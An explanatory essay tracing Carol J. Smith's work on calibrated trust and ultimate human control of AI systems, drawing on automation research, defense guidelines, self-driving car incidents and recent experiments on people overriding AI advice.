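# Carol J. Smith on calibrated trust and human control of AI systems

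## Before 2019: research on trust in automation and Smith's work on self-driving cars

Carol J. Smith studies how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) and other complex machines. Her first main claim is that people should trust an AI system only as far as its abilities in the situation at hand warrant, which researchers call calibrated trust. Her second is that people must keep what she calls ultimate control, meaning that they can monitor a system, override it and shut it off, and that they make the final decision on grave matters. Calibrated trust and ultimate control depend on each other, because someone who trusts a machine too much may never use its off switch, and even someone who judges the machine perfectly can do little without one.

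Smith began her career in 2001 in user-experience research, the study of what people need from a product and how they use it. She joined Uber's self-driving car unit in 2017, as she recalled on the podcast Experiencing Data in *What Can Carol Smith's Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us* (2020). By November 2019, when she appeared on The Informed Life's *Carol Smith on Artificial Intelligence*, she had moved to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Carnegie Mellon University research center funded by the US Department of Defense. By 2024, when she spoke at the UXPA Boston conference, she was leading SEI's AI Trust Lab. The latest biography found, IA Conference's *Carol J. Smith*, is undated but probably from about 2025. It lists her in the same post, with the rank of principal research scientist.

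### Trust, reliance and the scale from distrust to overtrust

The idea of calibrated trust is much older than Smith's use of it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, credits it to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir. Much of the early research concerned autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls, and it grew out of a practical worry that people were relying on failing machines and rejecting ones that worked.

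*Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004), gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and Seppelt describe in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, shows how overtrust can last for a whole day. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The error grew for more than 24 hours, while the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course and gave no indication that the data had become poor. The crew followed the chart and disregarded nearby boats, lights on the shore and changes in the color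 of the water until the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt interpret the accident as a fault of the design itself, rather than a malfunction in an otherwise good system, because the design did nothing to counter people's tendency to rely too heavily on machines that usually work.

In everyday terms, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Lee and See define it more strictly as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the act of depending on the system, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a suggested route. Trust usually guides reliance, but an operator may trust a controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and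 Seppelt cite research on a route-planning aid in which the difference between operators' trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability strongly predicted whether they relied on it.

This is why Lee and See object to defining trust as a behavior. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often people follow an aid also captures the effects of workload, self-doubt and everything else that influences what people do.

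Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of a system that give people good reason to trust it. Lee and See group the relevant information into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A passenger who knows only that a car has performed well so far has little information to judge it by when it brakes for no visible reason.

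Lee and See plot trust against capability, which they also label trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, in which people rely on the system for things it cannot do. Distrust lies below the diagonal and may lead to disuse, in which people don't use a capable system. "Distrust" is milder here than in ordinary speech, since it includes trusting a system quite a lot but less than its capability warrants.

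In the talk slides *Navigating the Complexity of Trust*, Smith (2021) presents the same conditions in nearly the same words, as a continuum with calibrated trust in the middle. She credits a 2012 handbook chapter by Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee, who also co-wrote the 2004 review. A single line is easier to understand than a graph, but it can mislead because a level of trust that would be overtrust in a weak system may be distrust in a strong one. A company that surveys its customers and finds that they trust its product a great deal therefore still doesn't know whether their trust is calibrated.

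A person's trust can match a machine's capability on average and still be wrong in a particular situation. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely lowers trust. They also consider specificity, which is how closely trust follows particular functions and changing conditions. For example, a driver might trust a car to stay in its lane but not to brake for a cyclist, and might trust it less when it starts to rain. Specific trust is more likely to be right when the driver has to decide whether to rely on the car.

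### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an aid helps a person judge whether an object ahead is an obstacle. The aid is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. The person alone is right 75% of the time in both. Half of the cases occur in clear weather and half in fog.

| What the person does | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
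|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follows the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows it only in clear weather | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Follows it only in fog | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Complete trust and complete refusal each yield 150 right answers in 200 cases, while following the aid only in clear weather yields 165. The aid is equally good in every row, so the whole gain comes from knowing when to use it. Knowing the aid's average score would not help, because it is 75%, the same as the person's own.

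The gain also depends on the person reading the conditions correctly. If they mistake fog for clear weather, or the reverse, in one case out of five, the overall figure falls from 82.5% to 79.5%. If they are right only half the time, it falls back to 75%.

This example simplifies real decisions. It treats all mistakes as equally serious, though missing an obstacle is usually far worse than braking unnecessarily. The person can only follow the aid or ignore it, but Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. Most importantly, the person has accurate figures for each kind of weather, which users of a new system may not have.

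### Why people find it hard to calibrate trust or keep control

Without such figures, people have to learn from experience, which they do imperfectly. Trust generally rises when automation performs well and falls when it fails, but Lee and Seppelt report that trust changes gradually and lags behind actual performance. After a period of poor performance, trust can stay low even when the automation is working well again. It can also depend on features that seem to have nothing to do with capability, such as the colors and layout of the screen.

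In some studies that Lee and See review, certain people's trust changed substantially as the automation's capability changed, while other people's trust hardly changed. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This result is a reason not to equate a trusting disposition with overtrust. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they say this needs more study.

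As late as 2019, Kraus and colleagues wrote that research on the psychological processes that lead to calibrated trust was rather scarce. Researchers could define calibrated trust much better than they could tell designers how to achieve it.

The older research also suggests that Smith's claim about control is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Lee and Seppelt argue that people's role becomes more important as automation grows more powerful, because people have to handle the situations that the machine cannot. Yet automation can take away what they need to do this. The driver of a car that keeps itself in its lane can still see the road but may no longer feel it through the steering wheel. Skills also fade without practice, so some pilots occasionally switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. If that is right, an override button is of little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is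 wrong or who no longer knows what to do after pressing it.

### What Smith studied at Uber

Self-driving cars raise all of these problems for people in very different roles. Smith said on Experiencing Data that she worked with potential passengers, operators who handled information from the cars, and developers who built the system.

Smith studied what passengers would expect of a self-driving car and how the car could gain their trust. Operators needed to understand what the system required of them and what the car was about to do next. Smith described this relationship as human-machine teaming, in which people and machines depend on each other to finish a task. Developers needed information about the system that was easy to understand, with a high-level view that preserved the underlying complexity. In the interview, she described the problems she worked on but did not report results,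 so it is good evidence of what she thought important but not of what passengers or operators turned out to need.

Smith said that displays made for consumers, including Tesla's, mostly show speed and direction, whereas an expert who has to understand what the vehicle is doing needs far more detail about the surrounding scene. She compared this with the Bloomberg Terminal, a screen of financial data that looks like a mess to outsiders but is very useful to analysts. A technician repairing a system also needs different information than its user does. Smith thought that designers could find the right balance only by working with the people concerned and understanding their jobs deeply.

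The Royal Majesty accident gives some support to her worry about simple displays, since the ship's electronic chart looked clear and gave no indication that it was wrong. But more data might not have prevented the accident. The crew already had warnings in plain view and did not act on them, and an operator could miss a warning just as easily on a crowded screen.

Smith's most concrete example is the distance between two passing vehicles. She said a human driver wants a gap of three to five feet, though she was unsure of the usual figure. A self-driving car could pass by "the merest centimeter" and still be technically safe, but she doubted that many people inside would feel safe.

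A passenger who is frightened by a safe maneuver shows distrust on the scale above, but explaining the car's abilities better may not be the right remedy. Lee and See define trust in terms of the person's own goals, and a passenger usually wants a ride that is not terrifying as well as a safe one. A car that passes another with a centimeter to spare fails at one of those goals, however precise its steering is. The fear may also be sound judgment about the danger, because a gap that small leaves almost no room for a sensor error or a swerve by the other driver. So before engineers can say that passengers trust a car too little, they have to decide what the car should be good at, and passengers have a say in that.

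Smith also used the example to point out that people disagree about what is safe. She wondered, without claiming to have an answer, how to build a car that suits both an aggressive person and a careful one, whether that would take two different systems, and what would happen if the two people had to share.

Smith's own expectations of self-driving cars had been too high. She said that she joined Uber believing they were "right around the corner", and that she had been "somewhat ignorant" about the state of the technology. Test cars were driving through her neighborhood and seemed to be improving quickly, and she hoped that her children would use self-driving cars instead of learning to drive. By the December 2020 interview, she had given up that hope. Her mistake was a wrong forecast and not overtrust in the strict sense, since she was not depending on a car to do anything. But it resembled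 the overtrust described in the older research, because she saw the cars perform well on familiar streets and thought they were closer to ready than they were.

At the SEI, Smith's work shifted from passengers to soldiers. She said that many soldiers have no background in computer science or AI, and her work was to help them understand what a system was doing for them and keep proper control of it.

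## 2019 to 2021: a framework that leaves final decisions to people

Soon after she left Uber, Smith turned her views on control into a framework for teams to use while building AI systems. *Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) presents the framework, along with activities for learning what people need and what worries them. She wrote that developers must keep people safe and in control, particularly in government systems that affect large populations. She drew the framework from existing codes of ethics and good practice in software and interface design, but did not test whether teams that follow it build safer systems.

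### The four principles

Smith explained the framework's four principles on Experiencing Data in December 2020. An AI system should be accountable to humans, "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits", respectful of people and secure with their data, and honest and usable. The accountability principle covers ultimate human control.

The phrase "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits" means that a team should imagine the worst before it happens. Smith recommended "abusability testing", which she credited to Dan Brown, in which a team works through what could happen if someone hacked the system, switched it off by accident or used it to hurt another person. Her example was a violent partner who has moved out but still has the passwords to the home's smart thermostat and speakers, and can use them to make life there unbearable. A designer who has never felt threatened may not think of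 this, which is one of her reasons for wanting teams with varied life experience.

To be respectful and secure, a team collects only the data it needs and makes security easy enough that people don't write passwords on sticky notes. To be honest and usable, it tells people that they are dealing with a machine, what the machine's limits are, who built it and why its data might be questionable. Smith had recently heard of an organization that found its AI system was heavily biased about certain candidates. The staff could calibrate their trust only because someone had found the bias. They stopped using the system for those candidates but still used it for others because it was fast.

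Smith also wrote a checklist that prompts teams to discuss how they will control the system, when control should pass from person to machine and back, and how they will show users where the data came from. She wanted teams to have these discussions at the very start of a project because the results, like accessibility, are hard to add later. If the extra thought meant releasing something in three weeks instead of two, she considered that a win. A completed checklist is evidence that a team discussed the off switch, but someone still has to test whether it works.

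### Who decides, and who can undo the decision

Smith (2022) states the first principle most fully in the slides of a later talk, *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, where she credits her SEI blog post of March 2020. She writes that people must have ultimate control, including the ability to monitor and control risk. A person is responsible for final decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life, health or reputation. When the system makes a significant decision, people must get an explanation and be able to override, appeal and reverse the decision. The team must also explicitly define which responsibilities belong to people and which to the system.

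These rules protect different people. An override lets the operator step in while the machine is working. An appeal helps the person affected by the result, such as a rejected job applicant, who may never see the machine. Reversal only helps when someone can undo the harm. A bank can grant a loan it wrongly refused, but nobody can reverse a death, so a decision that could kill someone needs a person's judgment beforehand.

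Smith's slides do not define "significant". In another 2022 talk, *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) worked through the example of SmartPackage, an imaginary product that tracks a household's deliveries. Its significant decisions included turning notifications on and off and controlling what the camera captures. To divide the responsibilities, she asked whether the system or the customer should add new vendors and decide when to send an alert.

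This is easy enough for packages. But in a hospital or an army, a decision may follow many smaller ones, and the machine may have made most of them. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping the whole system to find the points where a person or a machine can choose what to do, and where responsibility for the consequences might lie. Such a map would add some of the detail that Smith's rule lacks.

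Smith also wants teams to plan ahead for shutting a system down. In her slides, she asks who can report a problem and to whom, whether to turn the system off, who needs to know and what the consequences will be. In her undated essay *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, she also asks who loses access or service. She says it is time to shut a system down if it is not behaving as expected and its makers are unsure why. Her cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist abuse in 2016. She blames the team for failing to anticipate this and having no plan for it.

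Stopping a machine can also cause harm, so an off switch needs a plan for what happens after it is used. On Experiencing Data, Smith imagined a military vehicle that crashes and hurts people after someone loses control of it. An automatic stop might prevent the crash, but she asked what new risk the stop would create. She left the question open, but in a war, a truck that halts by itself may leave its crew stranded under fire.

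### Why a person should decide

Smith gave a moral reason in the same interview. A soldier who makes a grave decision bears the responsibility for it, and an AI system cannot, because it has no rights or responsibilities. "It's just a computer," she said. This argument does not depend on how capable the machine is, because even one that made fewer mistakes than any soldier could not be responsible for those it made.

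But the argument does not fully support Smith's position. It shows that a person must answer for the result, but that person need not have made each decision. An airline answers for what its autopilots do, and a commander could answer for a weapon without approving every shot.

Her other reason is that people are better at certain things. One of the 2022 slides lists activities at which humans are "(still) better": exposing and recognizing bias, identifying downstream impacts, judgment, responding to change, sociopolitical nuance and taking context into consideration. She credits the list to *Perceptions of Function Allocation between Humans and AI-Enabled Systems* (2022), a conference paper she wrote with Amanda Muller. The slide gives no method or measurements, and the paper's title suggests a study of what people believe about the division of work rather than who does it better. The list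 is therefore weak evidence that people were better at these activities, even in 2022.

AI has since caught up with people on some of these skills. Forecasting real events takes judgment and a readiness to respond to change. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. People kept a clearer lead in judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), AI models chose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Smith may still be right about bias and political nuance, which neither test covers, but "judgment" is too broad a skill to assign permanently to people.

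The same slides cite Dekker and Woods's *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), which describes a more basic problem with such lists. The first half of the title is short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that giving a person's task to a machine also changes the person's remaining work. Someone who used to do the task may now have to watch the machine do it, which takes different skills.

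Smith took a more useful standard from that paper. She asked how observable a machine's behavior is and how easily people can direct it, especially when they are busy and the situation is new. A designer can apply this standard even to a machine that outperforms people at the task.

### Soldiers and defense contractors

Brian O'Neill, the host of Experiencing Data, asked how a principle about protecting people's lives and health could fit with war. Smith replied that "ideally" humans would always make the final decisions. She called it a difficult area and acknowledged that soldiers do not always follow the armed forces' ethical standards. Where a decision is up to the individual soldier, she wanted the soldier to make it and remain responsible for it. She worked mostly on early prototypes and did not describe how decisions were divided between people and machines in any weapon in use.

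Smith most directly influenced defense practice through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the part of the defense department that awards contracts for prototypes of new technology. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) credits her and her colleague Alexandrea Van Deusen with helping DIU develop its Responsible AI Guidelines, which apply the department's ethical principles for AI to DIU's own programs. DIU released the guidelines on November 15, 2021, after 18 months of work with SEI researchers and others, according to Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

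Those principles go back to a 2019 proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department. In a joint statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, Smith and DIU's Jared Dunnmon pointed out that the principles did not include instructions for engineers. The guidelines provide these in worksheets for planning, development and deployment. VentureBeat reported in *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) that companies have to define the task and how they will measure success, consider who could be harmed, plan audits and confirm that new data does not make the system worse.

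VentureBeat also noted that the guidelines do not mention autonomous weapons. DIU was using them on projects such as predictive health, underwater autonomy and supply chain analysis. The guidelines brought the kind of questions Smith favors into military purchasing but did not settle who decides whether to kill.

Dunnmon and Smith wrote that the work had accelerated programs and helped avoid bad outcomes, but they gave no figures. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* gives more detail on the eleven vendors that tried the guidelines that year. Some first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether the program complied, and one vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias for fear of revealing commercial secrets. DIU stressed that completing the process meant only that a company had identified and documented its problems, not that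 it had resolved them.

DIU's finding about monitoring matters most for ultimate control, because people cannot use an override in time if nobody is watching for when they need it. In many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a system after deployment, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Customers rarely set aside money for monitoring.

The Department of Defense's later toolkit for responsible AI draws on the DIU guidelines, among other sources, according to *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*. The toolkit's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* includes questions about who decides when to deactivate a system or return to an earlier version, and whether the person in charge of changes has the authority to correct problems. These are close to Smith's shutdown questions, but that does not prove she was their source.

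### Ultimate control and the debate about weapons

"Ultimate control" sounds like "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and many governments use in the debate about autonomous weapons. That phrase has no agreed definition, but "meaningful" is meant to exclude a person who presses a button without understanding what the weapon will do. It concerns the use of force, while Smith's phrase covers everything from weapons to package trackers and mainly describes powers, such as overriding a system or shutting it off. An operator can have these powers without the knowledge to use them, so ultimate control does not guarantee meaningful control. Smith relies on her principle of honesty and usability to supply the missing knowledge.

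US policy uses a third phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, the defense department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. The latest version found dates from January 2023. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets itself.

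Whether this would satisfy Smith depends on which decision counts as final, because the commander chooses to launch the weapon but leaves the machine to choose whom to strike. Her remarks about soldiers suggest that the final decision is the choice of whom to strike, but she did not say at what point in an attack the soldier must decide.

Unlike Smith's framework, the directive makes review compulsory. Certain autonomous weapons must pass one review before development and another before use. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* quotes a rule that changes to a weapon's algorithms or intended missions can put it outside an earlier approval. These reviews let an institution keep some control over a weapon even when no individual supervises each attack.

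### When control exists only on paper

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a serious problem for any rule that gives people the last word. Mary Cummings described in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) how people disregard contradictory information, or do not look for it, once they accept a computer's solution as correct. Time pressure can make this worse. An operator who has to review 120 recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each. The operator can reject any of them but has little chance to find out which ones are wrong.

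Lack of time is only one reason people supervise automation poorly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) links poor performance to problems with monitoring and trust, poor feedback from the machine, and people being less engaged when the machine does more of the work.

*Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, uses this to challenge the idea that people are most needed where the stakes are highest. Human oversight can work as a backstop in traffic management, where errors are visible and delay is tolerable, but it corrects errors less well in a crisis. This is a strong objection to Smith's principle in combat, but a weaker one elsewhere, because many grave decisions are not urgent. A doctor considering a risky operation can often take a day to question the machine's advice.

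Keeping a person in charge also slows decisions in combat. In slides from 2025, Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional education, concludes that a person cannot be "in the loop" of a single decision while AI speeds that decision up. It proposes a compromise in which a person makes the final decision in combat identification (telling friend from enemy) but only supervises the sensors, the merging of their data and the machine's recommendation.

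This follows Smith's rule as written, but the person's choice now depends on what the machine detected and how it combined the data, so automation bias could affect the step reserved for human judgment. Tsamados and colleagues (2024), writing about defense in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argue that control is better understood as produced jointly by people and machines than by a human supervisor alone. On that view, designers have to examine everything that leads up to the final decision, because leaving that decision to a person is not enough.

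Smith mentions automation bias on her 2022 slide about trust. The best answer in the same set of slides is a rule from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who studied the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The rule is that actions that put or keep a system in a safe state should be easy, and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard. A weapon designed this way might take several deliberate steps to fire and only one to stop, and do nothing if the operator did not respond.

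The rule would help a hurried operator who has doubts. It would do less for an operator who already believes the machine, because that person will complete the extra steps too, perhaps out of habit. The rule also works only if a safe state exists. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may be the most dangerous option, as stopping may be for the truck.

### Cars without a driver

Driverless cars pose a different problem, because they seem to do well with no one at the wheel to take over. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). A car's decisions in traffic can kill someone. If Smith's principle requires a person to make each of these decisions, it would forbid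 a service that has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

The figure compares Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under an alert supervisor, so it does not show that human control is useless. It is also an average, which can hide problems in particular situations. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Most human drivers would have understood what the patrol cars were doing, so this failure supports Smith's view that people are better at taking context into account.

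The ban also shows how people can still control cars that have no driver. Waymo can pause its service, as it then did for freeway rides nationwide, and regulators can close one type of road to its cars while leaving others open. As of November 18, the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The people making these decisions have time to look at evidence from the whole fleet, unlike a driver with two seconds to react. But they usually act after something has gone wrong, and they may not have a fix. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

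Smith's principle can accommodate driverless cars if the "final decision" means deciding where and when a machine may act by itself. But the same reading would allow a general to approve an autonomous weapon for a whole region and leave each strike to the machine, which is very different from the case of the soldier she described in 2020.

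## 2021 and 2022: how trust should change with evidence

In her November 2021 talk on the complexity of trust, Smith addressed how people who have the final say over a machine's advice decide when to believe it. In the slides, she defines trust as confidence in positive outcomes that prompts a person to give another party control of something important to them. That confidence rests on evidence of benevolence, integrity and ability, and trust changes with the context and with the person's confidence in that evidence.

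### Trust and handing over control

The three kinds of evidence come from a 1995 model of trust between people by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain that benevolence means having the other person's interests at heart, integrity means following principles they accept, and ability means being able to do what they expect. Ability is easy to apply to machines, but benevolence is harder because a machine arguably has no intentions, so Lee and See replaced it with the designers' purpose in building the system. Smith keeps the word "benevolence", which is useful if it makes a buyer ask whose interests a product serves, but misleading if a friendly voice makes the product itself seem to care.

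Smith's definition also seems to conflict with her demand that people keep ultimate control. If trust leads people to hand over control, it is hard to see how they can fully trust a system and still control it. The conflict is sharper under the 1995 model, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them.

Calibrated trust and ultimate human control are compatible if people hand over only part of the control and can take it back. People can then use calibrated trust to decide how much to hand over, as long as they keep ultimate control. A driver might let a car steer on a clear highway, take the wheel in a construction zone, and refuse to ride in a car without a brake pedal. Smith does not spell this out in her slides, but it is probably the best way to reconcile her claims.

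McGrath and colleagues note that trust reduces the need for time-consuming monitoring in human teams. However, a driver who stops monitoring a car may take back control too late.

### How trust rises and falls

Smith distinguishes changes in trust that follow an event, such as a good or bad interaction with the system, from those that come with time, as people receive new observations or recommendations. She adds that trust can decay when evidence is lacking. This may be sensible, since someone who last used a system a year ago does not know how it handles today's conditions.

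*User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that Smith cites on trust over time. In it, 21 people, mostly university students, played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A warning light came on when a simulated aid judged a glass faulty. The participant passed the glass or sent it for examination, learned whether it was faulty, and rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7. Each participant inspected 30 glasses with each of four aids. The first aid was always right. The others came in random order and were right about 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

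Failures affected trust more than successes did. With each person's ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by an average of 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.203, and a fifth added almost nothing. Failures lowered trust less as people gained experience, and trust in the three imperfect aids settled after 20 to 26 glasses. By the end, average trust matched the aids' accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9996.

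That correlation compares four averages, one for each aid, so it does not show that any one person's trust was right. The 45-minute session had no long period without evidence, so it did not test Smith's claim about decay.

The participants' trust ratings moved in the right direction, but this did not help them decide. They could not inspect a glass before deciding, so the light was their only evidence. As their trust in the aid fell, they sometimes went against it, which would generally make their decisions worse because it was right 70% of the time.

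Real systems can also fail much less often than these aids did. If each use of a system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a person has a 97% chance of seeing no failures in the first 30 uses, and would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. People therefore cannot learn the limits of a very reliable system from experience alone, so designers have to show them those limits some other way.

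### Showing people a system's limits

Smith wants designers to begin by studying the setting where people will use the system, and to test prototypes there. For example, a warning that works in a quiet office may fail in a noisy truck, and an office test would not reveal this. She also wants them to design for the purpose of the whole system, not just for separate tasks. They should show people the system's boundaries and the situations unfamiliar to it, provide evidence that people can understand, and give people control.

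In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. The updates helped them judge when the aid might be wrong, as knowing about the fog helped the person in the invented example above.

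Experiments with newer AI have had less success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared simpler and richer displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They had some ability to spot bad advice, overriding about 39% of it and only 28% of the good advice. But good advice was three times as common, so their overrides introduced more errors than they fixed. People were right about 64% of the time and would have done better by always following the AI.

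Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. In one condition, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the incorrect advice.

The power to override made the average decision worse, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants people to have the last word. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) also reviews research in which people working with AI tend to make worse judgments and decisions than the AI alone, though they do better at creating content. But averages treat all mistakes as equally serious. At the override rates in this experiment, overriding would still be worthwhile if following a piece of bad advice did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a piece of good advice, as it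 may in medicine or war.

Telling people about an AI system's risks has also produced mixed results. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 500 people considered using AI language models to find health information. Information about the risks reduced their trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the models. Lower trust is an improvement only for people who had trusted the models too much.

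In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. An exploratory analysis found that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Smith anticipated this problem in 2021, when she wrote on a slide that "explainability" isn't magic and transparency isn't clarity. She was more optimistic in her 2022 slides, where she advised designers to be transparent about a system's limitations and predicted that "humans will gain calibrated levels of trust". The recent experiments support her earlier caution.

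The pilots may have done better because they could also see whether the aircraft was responding. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed how often people accepted an AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions. The people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that it was unsure did not help them find the right answer. Someone who doubts an AI's medical advice may likewise have no check comparable to the pilots'.

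It may sometimes be better to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions on difficult questions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers did not find the same sign of overreliance when people answered smaller parts of the questions without seeing the AI's answers.

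### When a car hands over to its driver

Checking a machine's work takes time, which a driver may not have. Smith's 2022 slides include a scenario in which a semi-autonomous car, one that drives itself some of the time, meets an obstruction in the road. She credits it to a 2021 talk with Duane Degler. The slide labels the steps with single words, such as "identify", "hand off" and "learn", and does not describe them. One plausible reading is:

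1. The car identifies an obstruction that it cannot handle alone.
2. It instructs the driver to get ready.
3. It acts to reduce the danger, perhaps by slowing down.
4. It explains the problem, and the driver identifies the obstruction.
5. It hands control to the driver.
6. The driver assesses the situation and acts, perhaps by steering around the obstruction.
7. The driver and the car's developers learn from the event. The car may then recover and resume driving, a step that the slide marks with a question mark.

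*How IAs Can Shape the Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), the IA Conference's summary of the talk, describes people and AI systems as "(somewhat) autonomous entities" whose interactions require coordination and negotiation. In the 2021 slides, Smith notes that these interactions range from very short and hectic to longer and iterative. A driver approaching an obstruction may have only seconds, while a person can spend an hour going back and forth with a planning tool.

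Drivers also react more slowly when they have not been driving. *Human Factors Challenges of Semi Automated Driving* (Smiley, 2019) reports a simulator study in which people responded to critical events in 0.4 seconds when driving manually and 1.9 seconds in semi-automated mode. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 132 feet in the extra 1.5 seconds. It will travel even farther if the driver has to understand an explanation before responding.

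A quick alarm with the explanation afterward would probably work better in an emergency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, reported that the most effective handovers in experiments done for it included signals that drivers did not have to see. This illustrates why Smith wants designers to test in context, since a driver who is looking away can miss even a clear message on a screen.

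The car also needs a plan for a driver who does not respond. Riender Happee, who coordinated a European research project on automated driving, told Robohub that his team was close to concluding that the technology must always be ready to resolve the situation itself. In that case, the driver can keep the right to take over, but the car's safety should not depend on it, because the driver is not a reliable backup.

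After the event, the driver's trust should ideally drop only for similar obstructions. Lee and See call this specificity. Yu and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because each aid had only one task.

### Drivers who stop watching

In her 2021 talk, Smith followed the question "Is 100% Trust the Goal?" with a video of Tesla's Autopilot in heavy Los Angeles traffic. Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that the name suggests more capability than the system has, and that its designers allowed drivers to ignore warnings to pay attention.

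He quotes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The board called the crash an example of what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can" without adequately considering the human element.

The road safety regulator later reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot more generally. Tesla recalled more than two million US cars in December 2023 to strengthen the system's checks on driver attention. In April 2024 the regulator closed its investigation, finding that the original checks had been too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It described a critical safety gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. This is overtrust in Smith's sense, but the regulator traced it to the system's design, not only to the drivers.

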